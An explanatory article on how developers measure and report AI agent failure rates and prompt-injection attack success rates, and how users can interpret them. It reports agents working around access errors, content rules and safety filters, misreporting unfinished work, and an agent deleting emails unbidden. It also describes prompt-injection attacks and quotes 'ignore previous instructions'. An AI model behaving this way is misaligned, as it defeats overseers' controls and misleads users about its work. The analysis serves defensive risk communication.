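# How to communicate AI agent failure and attack rates so that users can make informed choices

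## AI agents, their failures, and what an informed choice requires

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for a user, such as browsing the web, sending email or running code. Agents sometimes get their tasks wrong, and attackers sometimes hijack them by hiding instructions in content the agents read. Developers test for both, and some publish the share of tasks an agent failed or the share of attacks that succeeded. These rates could help a person decide whether to let an agent into her email account, but often she can't tell what they mean for her. They come from developers' tests of an agent set up in one particular way, and most research on how people read such figures concerns medicine and safety, not software.

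### What an agent does that a chatbot does not

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body, loosely describes an agent as a system that uses external tools to pursue a goal on a user's behalf. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) used a stricter definition in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 prominent products. They counted a product as an agent only if it could work with little supervision, break a broad goal into steps, change things outside the conversation and handle loosely worded requests. In practice, they looked for systems that could reliably make at least three tool calls by themselves and had permission to write to a computer as well as read from it.

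For example, a user might connect an AI agent to her email, calendar and a stored payment card, then ask it to deal with the overnight mail and get her to a conference in Lisbon for under 400 euros. A chatbot would respond with text, perhaps some draft replies and a list of flights, and she would have to send the replies and book the flight herself. The agent opens the messages, archives some and answers others, then goes to an airline's website, fills in her details and pays.

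Products like this exist. According to its website, OpenClaw, an agent popular in Silicon Valley, can clear an inbox, send emails and check the user in for flights (Ahmed, 2026, *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*). *Meta reveals its AI agent* (Bell, 2026) describes another that shops, sends emails and plans trips. But United Airlines has banned agents from booking flights for customers (Stoltz, 2026, *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents*), so our user would have to buy a United ticket herself.

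Chatbots often cause harm when people act on what they read, whereas agents can cause it directly, as Staufer and colleagues point out. *Delegation Rights* (2026) explains that an agent works inside the user's accounts and exercises the user's own rights, while a search engine returns links from outside those accounts. How much an agent can do there depends on its tools. According to *How are AI agents used?* (2026), an agent that can only reason and write may deceive its user, but one that can send email, modify a database or transfer cryptocurrency can take irreversible actions. Users may not notice when they go from using a chatbot to using an agent, because the same chat window can both answer questions and make purchases.

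### Errors and attacks

Some bad outcomes happen without an attacker. The agent might book the right flight on the wrong day, fail to book the hotel, or book everything correctly but also accept a calendar invitation that the user meant to decline.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, tried OpenClaw on a small practice inbox, telling it to check with her before acting, and then used it on her real one. The agent lost that instruction when it condensed its record of the conversation, a step called compaction, and began deleting emails in bulk. Stop commands from her phone had no effect, and she had to run to the computer that hosted the agent. Accounts of the damage differ. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records an attempt to delete emails, while *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 200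 messages were lost and could not be recovered.

Wang and colleagues collected 695 publicly documented incidents. In many of them, the system misread an ordinary request, with no adversary involved. One journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs nearby, and it had a dozen delivered to his home for about $31. The collection shows what can happen but not how often, since it includes only failures that became public, and the researchers decline to treat their counts as a measure of prevalence.

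Other bad outcomes come from prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in content an agent reads, so that the agent obeys the attacker. Agents are vulnerable because the user's request and a stranger's email both reach the model as text, with no firm boundary between instructions to follow and material to process. In a Frontier Model Forum example that could have come from our user's inbox, an unknown sender's message contains hidden text directing the agent to gather sensitive emails and forward them. For travel, OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes a comment or review on a listing that steers the agent to the wrong choice or helps an attacker steal the user's card details.

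A year ago, in November 2025, OpenAI had not yet seen attackers adopt prompt injection in a significant way. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that by July 2026 the security firm Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. This shows that such pages exist, but not how often any one user's agent will land on one.

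An error and an attack can look identical to the user, who may find money missing or an email sent to the wrong person in either case. Users still need separate numbers for the two because an agent can make a mistake on any ordinary task, whereas an injection requires an attacker to place something where the agent will encounter it, and the attacker can revise the attack and try again. An agent can also do well on one measure and badly on the other, for example by sorting mail almost flawlessly but being easy to hijack, or by resisting every attack in a test but booking an appointment for the wrong date.

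Both numbers also depend on safeguards, the protections that developers add around a model, such as filters on what it reads and checks on what it does. Some are probabilistic, such as a filter that catches most malicious emails but misses a few. Others are fixed limits that hold whatever the model does, such as a rule that the agent may send mail only to approved addresses. The forwarding attack needs an agent that can see private data, read material from strangers and communicate with the outside world, a combination that some security practitioners call the "lethal trifecta". A fixed limit that removes any one of these abilities stops the attack, even if the model follows the instructions in the hidden text. But such limits also make the agent less useful. For example, an agent that reads mail only from known senders will never see the first message from the conference organiser in Lisbon.

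A rate for a model is therefore not a rate for the agent built on it. Wang and colleagues argue that the same model can fail differently on the same task under different set-ups. Leon Staufer makes a similar point in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, saying that behaviour critical to safety comes from an agent's planning, tools, memory and policies as well as from the underlying model. Developers usually publish test results in a system card, a report released with a model. At the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues found system cards specific to the agent for only 4 of the 30 products they studied, and no internal safety results for 25 of them. Many users who wanted to consult a rate have therefore had none, or have had one that describes something other than the product they were considering.

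### Who reads the rates, and what they decide

Consumers, company buyers and software developers can all use failure and attack rates to decide whether to use an agent, for which tasks, with what access and with how much checking. Each group makes different parts of that decision, and for different people.

The consumer decides for herself whether to use an agent and what to let it do. She could let it sort mail but not send any. She could have it search for flights without being logged in anywhere, then enter the card number herself. A single rate for the agent doesn't help her much with these choices, because she wants to know how the risk changes from one arrangement to the next.

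A company buyer decides for other people. If she switches the agent on for 2,000 employees, something could go wrong in any of their mailboxes, and an employee whose mail leaks may have had no say in the decision. She can restrict features for the whole workforce, which a consumer has no need to do. She may also be buying a product that runs unsupervised. Staufer and colleagues describe business agents that start work when an email arrives and finish it without human involvement.

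Software developers who build an agent on another company's model choose the agent's tools and permissions, and when it must stop for approval. These choices affect the risk to everyone downstream. Some agent-building platforms offer protections only as optional modules, so a developer who misreads a failure or attack rate for the model alone may ship a product with too few protections.

All of these readers have reason to be somewhat wary of relying on checking. It is probably the safe option for a non-refundable ticket, but an approval step can fail. Wang and colleagues list cases where the agent skipped it or where it was missing for the one operation that mattered, and they cite research on how people gradually start approving without looking. The Frontier Model Forum worries about an "illusion of oversight" for the same reason. Checking also reduces the benefit of using an agent. A user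 who carefully reads every reply before it goes out saves little more than some typing.

### The standard of an informed choice

Medicine has argued over informed choice for longer than the software industry has, mostly about screening tests that help some people and harm others. In the usual definition, which Ghanouni, Renzi and colleagues (2016), in *Common methods of measuring ‘informed choice’ in screening participation*, review and criticise, a person chooses informedly when she knows the relevant facts and acts in line with her own values. Britain's General Medical Council asks that patients hear about the benefits, risks and burdens of each option and its likelihood of success. An agent's user has settings she can change, and she relies on test evidence about a product that changes quickly, so her list needs to be a little longer. She must know:

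- How likely the harm is for her. That depends on what she asks the agent to do, how often, and who can get a message in front of it, none of which a developer's test can know in advance.
- How bad it would be. A misfiled newsletter costs a minute, a forwarded bank statement a good deal more. The potential damage grows with the permissions she has granted, so she partly sets this herself.
- What she gains. Some consumers say agents simplify their lives and save them money, CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks* reports. A reader who sees only the risk has no reason ever to accept it.
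- What would lower the risk, by roughly how much, and at what cost in convenience.
- How sure anyone is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap": tests before release do not reliably predict risk in real use.

An informed choice can be a decision not to use something. The trial in *Informed choice about breast cancer prevention* gave women an online decision aid about drugs that lower the risk of breast cancer. Of the women who used it, 53% made an informed decision about whether they intended to take a drug, compared with 6% of a control group, and 89% of the informed decisions were against taking one. The number of prescriptions would therefore be a poor measure of the aid's success. Similarly, a disclosure about an AI travel agent may be successful even if it leads half of all users to withhold their payment card.

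The 53% should not be taken too literally. Ghanouni and colleagues describe another screening study in which 88% of choices counted as informed when the pass mark was 8 correct answers out of 13, but only 19% when it was 13. The gap between the trial's groups is better evidence than either group's figure alone, since both groups faced the same pass mark. Ghanouni and colleagues advise reporting each item of knowledge separately. This would suit agents well, because a user may understand how bad a leak would be without knowing how likely it is.

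Supplying a fact also doesn't mean that anyone has absorbed it. In one survey, most older British adults wanted all the available information about screening, but the medical literature is so complex that giving them all of it is practically impossible. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication* recommends instead comparing the decisions people face with what they already believe, then supplying what is missing or misunderstood. Our user may know that software makes mistakes. If she also believes that only she can give her agent instructions, she most needs to know that it can also take instructions from an email.

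### Informing and persuading

Calibration is how closely the risk a user believes in, or acts on, matches the actual risk. Suppose an agent, set up in a particular way, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking something private within a year. One user thinks the chance is 1 in 10 and refuses to use the product. Another thinks a leak is impossible and has connected all her accounts. An alarming banner will make both more cautious, which helps the second user but pushes the first further from the truth. A reassuring badge will do the reverse. Either message would change usage figures, so a company could report that it "worked" without knowing whether users understood the risk any better.

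*Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* reports two British experiments in which participants read either a persuasive message or a balanced one that set out benefits, risks and uncertainties. On nuclear power, the persuasive message produced stronger support, even though its readers rated the information as less trustworthy. On COVID-19 vaccines, the two messages were trusted equally overall and led to similar intentions to get vaccinated. In both experiments, readers who started out negative or neutral trusted the balanced message more. These results concern support and trust, so they don't show which message left people with more accurate beliefs. They do give a developer some reason to doubt that candour about risk must reduce the public's trust in it.

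Risk communicators have long been tempted to persuade. In the interview *Baruch Fischhoff* (2020), the psychologist recalls technologists in the 1970s, some from companies promoting nuclear power, who wanted help getting the public to see great benefits and low risks. *Risk Perception and Communication, Plugged‐In* finds that this attitude is still common among the people who practise and pay for risk communication. By contrast, the first rule in *Five rules for evidence communication* (Blastland, Freeman and colleagues, 2020) is to inform, not persuade. *‘Sneaky’ Persuasion in Public Health Risk Communication* bases its ethical case on what readers expect. Risk communication looks like information, people reasonably take it as such, and a message designed to steer them exploits that expectation.

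A developer can still give users advice, such as not to leave an agent alone on a banking site, because users can recognize it as a recommendation. Picking the most reassuring of several true numbers is different, because a percentage in a system card looks like information and readers have no way of knowing that anyone picked it.

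## What failure rates and attack success rates measure

A developer can choose among several accurate rates to report, because whoever runs the test decides what to count and what to divide by. The failure rate is the share of tasks an agent gets wrong, leaves undone or completes with unwanted side effects when no attacker is involved. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that succeed once the agent encounters them. Testers measure both in much the same way, by building a set of situations, running the agent through them and checking what it did.

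### How a task benchmark yields a failure rate

An agent's failure rate is the share of its test runs that fail a check. To test how well an agent books travel, for example, testers might build a copy of an airline's website and ask the agent to book a ticket to Lisbon for under 400 euros. A program then checks whether the mock booking system holds a suitable ticket. A few hundred such tasks, each with its own check, make a benchmark.

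Testers often run each task more than once, since a model given the same request twice may take different steps. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, describes a test of the company's coding agent on 61 computer security requests that it ought to help with, such as testing a website for vulnerabilities. Anthropic ran each request ten times, and the agent helped in 98.4% of the 610 runs, or all but about ten.

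The same average success rate of 98.4% could mean quite different things for a user, depending on how those ten failures were spread across requests. If they all came from one request, then 60 of the 61 requests worked every time, and she could learn to avoid the other one. If they came from ten different requests, only 51 of the 61 (84%) worked every time, and she would have no way of telling which would fail next.

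Benchmark designers use two measures of success over repeated tries. Pass@k is the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k tries, while pass^k is the share that it solves in all k. If an agent handles the overnight mail correctly on 90% of mornings, and each morning is independent of the others, it is almost certain to get at least one of five mornings right but has only a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of getting all five right. Pass@k suits a programmer who can run the agent five times, test each version of the code and keep one that works. Someone choosing an inbox agent should look at pass^k, because a bad attempt can't be discarded once the email has been sent.

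The rate also depends on the choice of tasks. Developers tend to favour hard tasks, because a test that every model passes doesn't show which model is better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the company built some of its safety tests around cases its existing models handled badly, and that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. An agent that fails 20% of tasks like these may fail much less often on a user's routine errands, or more often if those errands are messier than the benchmark tasks.

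### Failures that a task score leaves out

A program that checks only whether the agent bought the ticket will pass an agent that also added unwanted travel insurance. Testers have to check for side effects separately.

OpenAI tested agents in mock workplace applications, including email, messaging and sales software. The tasks had ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but every task could be completed safely. GPT-6 Astra caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak, in 3.4% of cases, compared with 18.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI then added a written policy on when the agent must stop and ask the user, and the rates fell to 3.0% for Astra and 8.0% for Sol. OpenAI's users get this policy by default.

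With the policy in place, Astra made unauthorised transactions at a rate of 4.3% and leaked data at a rate of 4.5%. Both are higher than the overall rate of 3.0%, so each type of harm must have its own smaller denominator, presumably the tasks in which that harm was possible. The unauthorised transaction rate is more relevant to a user who plans to give the agent her payment card, because the overall rate includes tasks where the agent had nothing to spend. The policy cut Sol's unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%, but it did not reduce Astra's data leaks, which were at 4.3% without it and 4.5% with it.

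Some agents complete a task by getting around an obstacle they should have respected. When OpenAI blocked the agent with an access error or a content rule, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. The stakes were mostly low, and OpenAI had turned off outside controls that might have stopped the agent. An ordinary benchmark might still have counted many of those runs as successes, because the agent completed the task.

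Agents also report work they haven't done. OpenAI found that Sol misrepresented its coding work four times as often as Astra did, and was ten times as likely to omit from its final message that its search tool was unavailable. Anthropic reports that the model behind Fable 5.1 falsely claims to have finished a task less often than its predecessors. Readers can use these comparisons to rank models, but they can't judge how far to trust any of them without the underlying rates. Users who rely on the agent's own summary have more reason to want those rates, because a false report gives them no sign that they should check the work.

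Developers also count failures in real use, again with a different denominator. While monitoring internal use, Anthropic caught the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions. A completion is a single response from the model. An agent may produce hundreds of them during one long task, so the share of tasks affected could be much higher than 0.01%.

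### Attempts and scenarios

Attack tests involve all of these choices, plus the choice of attacker. In its coding tests, Anthropic used Shade, an attacking program made by the security firm Gray Swan. Shade improves its hidden instructions through automated search, reinforcement learning and insights from human testers. Gray Swan trained it on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against the newer models on the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Anthropic also reports results for a stronger version of Shade, trained for longer and on more varied attacks.

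Anthropic gives each result in two units. The attempt-level rate is the share of all attack attempts that succeed. The scenario-level rate is the share of test situations in which at least one attempt succeeds. For Fable 5.1, the results were:

| Test | Attempts per scenario | Attempts that succeeded, without added safeguards | Scenarios lost, without | Attempts that succeeded, with added safeguards | Scenarios lost, with |
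|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browser use | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

In the computer-use test, the agent works a computer through its graphical interface, as a person would with a mouse and keyboard.

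For coding alone, a company could use the table to accurately report any of eight attack success rates for Fable 5.1, from 2.05% to 95% (38 of 40).

The attempt-level rate is closer to what a person wants to know if a single malicious email reaches her agent. The scenario-level rate matters more to an organisation facing a persistent attacker, who needs to succeed only once. Neither rate can be calculated from the other without knowing how the successes are spread across scenarios.

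Successful attacks were spread very unevenly across scenarios in these tests. If every attempt in the first coding test had carried the same 2.05% chance of getting past the safeguards, Shade would have succeeded in about 39 of the 40 scenarios within 200 attempts. It succeeded in only 18. It must have succeeded repeatedly in some of those, so the 2.05% average describes few of the scenarios well. A user whose work resembles one of the more vulnerable scenarios faces a higher attack success rate than the published one, and she can't tell this from the average.

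The same safeguards can also look strong when measured by attempts and weak when measured by scenarios. Against the earlier attacker, they cut successful attempts by 78% and reduced the number of broken scenarios by 13. Against the stronger attacker, they also cut successful attempts by about 78%, but reduced the number of broken scenarios by only two. The contrast is sharper for Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model. With its reasoning on, safeguards cut the stronger attacker's success rate from 90.93% to 18.21% of attempts, but the attacker still broke all 40 scenarios.

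Even the ranking of two products can depend on whether we count attempts or scenarios. In the computer-use test, two of 2,800 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1, each in a different scenario. Five succeeded against Opus 5 with its reasoning on, all in the same scenario. Fable 5.1 therefore had the lower attack success rate per attempt (0.07% against 0.18%), but attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in fewer scenarios (1 of 14 against 2). Anthropic treats the difference in attempts as noise, which is surely right with so few successes.

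### Who attacks, and how many tries they get

On the same 40 scenarios with the same number of attempts, switching from the earlier version of Shade to the stronger one raised Fable 5.1's attempt-level rate from 9.26% to 56.87% and Opus 5's from 2.68% to 90.93%. A stronger attacker can therefore raise one product's rate much more than another's and change which one looks safer. A buyer who saw only the first test would have concluded that Opus 5 was the safer of the two for coding, but the second test suggests that Fable 5.1 is.

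Anthropic calls these tests deliberately permissive. Shade trains on the same scenarios it is tested on and gets 200 tries at each. Real attackers usually don't know how their target has set up its agent, and each further try makes detection more likely. That is a good reason not to read 56.87% as anybody's everyday risk. But an attacker could recreate some of the test's conditions. Anthropic notes in the same system card that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes. The attacker then gets a thousand tries while contacting each user only once. A determined attacker could also subscribe to the product and practise on it in private.

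An attack success rate depends heavily on the number of attempts, even when the attacks stay the same. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in a Gray Swan test of Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, one strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. The rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. For its successor, Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports that a single attempt against a computer-use agent succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those last two percentages match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, and Anthropic's later computer-use test has 14 scenarios. If the earlier test also had 14, the gap between 78.6% and 57.1% is three scenarios.

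Testers also choose between fixed and adaptive attacks. A fixed test runs the same list of attacks against every model, and it is inexpensive and repeatable. An adaptive attacker revises the attack after seeing how the agent responds, as a person with something to gain would. The two methods can give very different results. In early tests that the US AI Safety Institute published in 2025, known attacks hijacked an agent 11% of the time and newly devised ones 81%. That model is long out of date, but fixed lists still have the same weakness. Anthropic warns that they can create a false sense of security, because a model may resist familiar attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones.

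According to SecurityBrief, researchers at Google also found that basic defences greatly reduced the success of simple attacks on its Gemini model but worked less well against adaptive ones. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* describes Google's response, an evaluation framework that keeps running adaptive attacks against past, current and future versions of the model.

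Shade is somewhere between a fixed and an adaptive attacker. It learned by trial and error on older models, and Gray Swan stopped updating it before the test began. An attacker that could keep learning on Fable 5.1 might succeed more often.

The browser test is closer to a fixed test. Anthropic took attacks from testing against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, and applied them to newer models, with ten attempts per scenario instead of 200. The 0 of 110 in the table therefore comes from attacks that nobody had tuned to Fable 5.1 and its full safeguards. A zero is also less reassuring when the test is small.

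### Safeguards and the model that answers

"With safeguards" means different things in different rows of the table. In the coding and computer-use tests, it means prompt injection probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it and flag anything that looks like a planted instruction. In the browser test, it means auto mode, which combines those probes with a second filter that blocks dangerous actions the model tries to take, so an attack has to get past both.

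This makes it hard to match the rows to products that people use. Auto mode is now the default permission mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but the coding results with safeguards include only the probes. The default product might do better than 12.80% against the stronger attacker, but the table doesn't show by how much. In the browser test, the version without safeguards isn't a real product, because Claude Cowork, the Anthropic agent used in the test, always runs the probes. Someone who uses Cowork with auto mode off has only the probes, and the table doesn't give an attack success rate for that setup. It could be anywhere between zero and 2.64%.

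Results reported for Fable 5.1 can include answers from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 has filters for requests related to hacking and biology, and when one triggers, the system can pass the request to the older model. These filters stayed on throughout the tests, even in the columns without added safeguards. In the first coding test, Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 had answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1, and every successful attack hit Opus 4.8. With the stronger attacker, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of requests, and again all the successful attacks were against it. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests directly, with no successful attacks.

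The 9.26% figure is a reasonable measure of how the product fared in this test, but a poor measure of the model named in the table. It also doesn't show that Fable 5.1 is immune on its own, because the filter determines which requests reach it, and those requests may be easier to resist than the rest. In the browser test, 21 of the 29 successful attacks went through an older model, but the other eight did not.

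The rate also depends on how much the model reasons before acting. Opus 5's computer-use rate was 0.18% with extended reasoning on and 3.57% with it off. Gray Swan found that some runs labelled as having reasoning off in earlier system cards had used it, so the rates published for those runs were mislabelled in a way no reader could have noticed.

Finally, testers decide what counts as a success. Anthropic checked the successful browser attacks by hand and judged them all low severity. In Google's method, an attack succeeds only if it extracts sensitive information from a user's conversation that the attacker hasn't already seen. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* notes that this is harder than getting the model to produce a generic bad response. The percentage alone doesn't show how severe the successful attacks were, and a 5% rate of stolen secrets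 would be much worse than a 5% rate of trivial detours.

### The Gray Swan benchmark and its revision

A shared benchmark removes some of these differences. Gray Swan built one with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several developers. Gray Swan picked attacks that worked across many models from public competitions in which people tried to hijack agents. The attacks aim to cause irreversible harms such as data theft, deleted files and unwanted payments. The version in the Fable 5.1 system card has 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios.

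The result is the chance that an attacker finds at least one working attack within a set number of attempts. For Fable 5.1, this was 0.1% after one attempt, 0.7% after ten and 1.0% after 15. As with a scenario-level rate, one successful attack is enough for a situation to count as a failure, but a limit of 15 attempts makes the test much easier to pass than Shade's limit of 200.

The benchmark also differs from Shade on which kind of work is riskiest. In the benchmark, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 within 15 attempts in 4.1% of cases in computer use, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in other tool use. With Shade, coding had by far the highest rate, and computer use had almost no successful attacks. The tests use different attacks, so either result may be correct for its own conditions. But a developer couldn't responsibly use just one of them to tell users that coding is safer than letting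 an agent control the screen.

In the summer of 2026, Opus 5 had an attack success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts on this benchmark, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The September system card lists a rate of 4.8% for Opus 5, more than double the earlier figure, although the model name and number of attempts are the same.

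The main change was to the benchmark, which gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, over a third of the new total. The attacks come from competitions, and models targeted there tend to do worse on the benchmark because competitors tailored their attacks to them. Anthropic therefore stopped reporting results for some older models that had been recent targets, which allowed the report to use more of the competition data. At the same time, Gray Swan began running Anthropic's models with the filters that can hand a request to an older model, so the rise from 2.0% to 4.8% can't be attributed to the new attacks alone. The attacks are the more likely cause, because handing over requests made little difference to the results for Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 on this benchmark, but Anthropic's breakdown doesn't cover Opus 5.

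The revision would easily mislead someone comparing products over time. A reader who remembered 2.0% for Opus 5 and then saw 1.0% for Fable 5.1 would think the rate had halved. On the same version of the benchmark, it fell from 4.8% to 1.0%, nearly fivefold. A rate should therefore be reported with the version of the test that produced it.

### What different companies report

OpenAI publishes its main prompt injection result as a defender success rate, averaged per query to the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.79%, up from 96.23%, so 0.21% of queries ended in a successful attack. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the same model had an attack success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's system card therefore contains two attack success rates for hidden instructions against Astra that differ by a factor of about 40. The two tests use different attacks, and they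 also measure success differently, since the first averages over single queries and the second gives the attacker 15 attempts.

OpenAI uses a stricter count in one test of jailbreaks, where the user herself tries to get forbidden help from a model. The model gets credit only if it withstands every attempt the attacker is allowed. If OpenAI counted prompt injection results the same way, they would be easier to compare with Anthropic's scenario-level rates.

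The company also reports resistance to "direct" attacks, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions. Astra resisted 99.99% of these. That rate matters to a software developer whose customers may misbehave, but a consumer has no reason to attack an agent that works for her. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes low failure rates for direct attacks on GPT-5.6 and higher ones for attacks that arrived through tools and outside content. A headline based on the direct rate would have misled most people who use agents about the danger they face.

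Scores from successive OpenAI cards can't be read as a trend either. VentureBeat lists robustness scores of 0.998 for GPT-5.4-thinking and 0.963 for GPT-5.5, against known attacks in a single setting. OpenAI has since retired two older prompt injection tests because recent models scored close to the maximum, and the Astra result comes from a newer test with an automated attacker. The apparent dip and recovery across 0.998, 0.963 and 99.79% may therefore not be real.

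VentureBeat compares OpenAI's score of 0.963 with a figure of 31.5% for an Anthropic browser agent before safeguards, and explains why the two shouldn't be ranked against each other. The Anthropic figure is the share of attack attempts that succeeded across 129 browser environments when the attacker adapted in real time. Converting OpenAI's score into a 3.7% attack success rate would put both results in the same form, but the tests would still differ.

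Google and Meta have given users less information. VentureBeat found no prompt injection rate in either company's system cards, and Google's card for Gemini 3 discussed the subject under mitigations. Google, at least, does test for prompt injection and has described its methods in some detail. Anthropic's card includes a figure for one Google model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, against which attackers succeeded 9.2% of the time within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. That was the lowest rate among the other companies' models that Anthropic listed, most of which were between 24% and 53%.

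Gray Swan's benchmark comes closest to a common measure. Anthropic reports an attack success rate of 1.0% for Fable 5.1, and OpenAI reports 8.5% for Astra. Both tests allowed 15 attempts and used attacks from the 2026 competitions, 1,804 in one test and 1,810 in the other. OpenAI tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, whereas Gray Swan tested the Claude models without protections specific to prompt injection. That difference should, if anything, have helped Astra. The results are good evidence that Fable 5.1 resisted these attacks better, but they don't show how either model would do against an attacker who had trained on it for weeks.

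Such comparisons go out of date quickly. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 three weeks after the Fable 5.1 card. The Opus 5.5 *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model matches or beats Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. On November 9, ten weeks after the Fable 5.1 rates came out, Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), notes that the new model's system card has its own section on prompt injection.

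Even detailed reporting can leave readers with the wrong impression. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, criticises the card for these earlier models because it disclosed weaker resistance to prompt injection inconspicuously, beneath a reassuring headline. A milder version of this criticism could be made of the Fable 5.1 card. Its opening summary mentions prompt injection mainly to report that the model is Anthropic's most robust yet on Gray Swan's benchmark. The coding results, including the 56.87%, appear more than 80 pages later.

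## From a test result to a user's own chance of harm

Suppose a developer reports that 2% of prompt injections succeed against its email agent. This is a conditional rate, which applies only once an attack has reached the agent, so it isn't a user's overall chance of getting hacked. To work out her own risk, a user also needs to know how often her agent will face an attack and how often a successful attack does damage. A 2% success rate is alarming if attacks arrive every day, but her risk is zero if nobody ever attacks her agent.

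### The chance of harm per task

For attacks, the calculation has three parts:

Chance of harm per task = chance of meeting an attack × chance that the attack succeeds × chance that a successful attack does harm

A user's chance of harm depends on how often the agent encounters attacks, how often it obeys them, and whether obeying them causes harm. The first depends mainly on what the agent reads, and attack tests estimate the second. The third depends largely on what the agent has permission to do, as Underhill notes in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). For example, an agent that obeys an instruction to forward bank statements does no harm if it can't send anything.

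In an invented example, one agent browses the web and another reads an inbox open to the public. Both have an attack success rate of 2%, and half of the successful attacks do harm.

| Invented numbers | Browsing agent | Public inbox agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Tasks that meet a planted instruction | 100 | 5,000 |
| Tasks in which the attacker takes control | 2 | 100 |
| Tasks that end in harm | 1 | 50 |

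The chance of harm per task is 0.001% for the browsing agent and 0.05% for the inbox agent. Both are far below 2%, but the inbox agent's is 50 times higher, although a system card would show the same attack success rate for both. If the developer halved that rate, the inbox agent would still cause 25 harms, many more than the browsing agent did before. A user may therefore gain more by changing what her agent reads than by switching to a product with a better score. She can also change the third part. If 45 of the 50 harms involved sending an email, she could prevent those 45 by making the agent save drafts instead.

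The multiplication works only if all three parts describe the same attacks, and published rates usually describe attacks that testers chose. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Between 0.5% and 8.5% succeeded, depending on the model. The competitors could see the agent's whole conversation, which a stranger sending an email can't. An attempt also counted only if the agent took a harmful action and concealed it, so these rates already include some of the third part, the chance that an attack does harm. Multiplying them by a further 50% for harm might count the same thing twice.

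Real-world attacks can give quite different rates. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) took 100 injections from live websites and had 13 models summarise the pages that contained them. Closed-source models such as GPT followed the injected instruction in 0.6% of trials and small open models in 4.2%. The models only wrote summaries, so the trials don't show how often an agent with tools would have done something harmful.

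The calculation for ordinary failures is shorter because the agent can fail on any task. Suppose an agent fails 3% of tasks and one failure in 100 does real harm, which makes 30 harms in 100,000 tasks. The browsing agent's user would then be much more likely to be harmed by a mistake than by an attack, even though the published failure and attack rates, 3% and 2%, look similar. This estimate applies to her only if the 3% comes from tasks like hers, and developers often test on harder ones.

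### How often agents meet attacks

No one seems to have published a measurement of how often users' agents encounter attacks. Researchers have instead counted planted instructions in some of the places agents read.

Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses in a public web archive from October 2025 for nearly 4,000 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". They checked the matches and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 per million. Most weren't meant to harm people using agents. Many told automated scrapers to return random numbers or other rubbish, and others were meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal information or copyrighted text. Of the 15,387 injections the researchers confirmed in the archive and two further sources, only 13 were meant to extract data, and nine of those just asked a model to reveal its own instructions.

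The risk also varied by type of site. Job listings and shopping sites had relatively high rates of injection, while banking and air travel sites had lower ones, so a user who wants an agent to book a flight may face somewhat less risk than one who wants it to shop.

Coding agents read a lot of text on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code and anyone with an account can post. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) examined 142.7 million posts there and found 2,281 with hidden text addressed to AI agents, or 16 per million. Two thirds of these were notes that projects had left for their own agents. Only 43 were attacks on other people's agents, or about one in 3.3 million posts.

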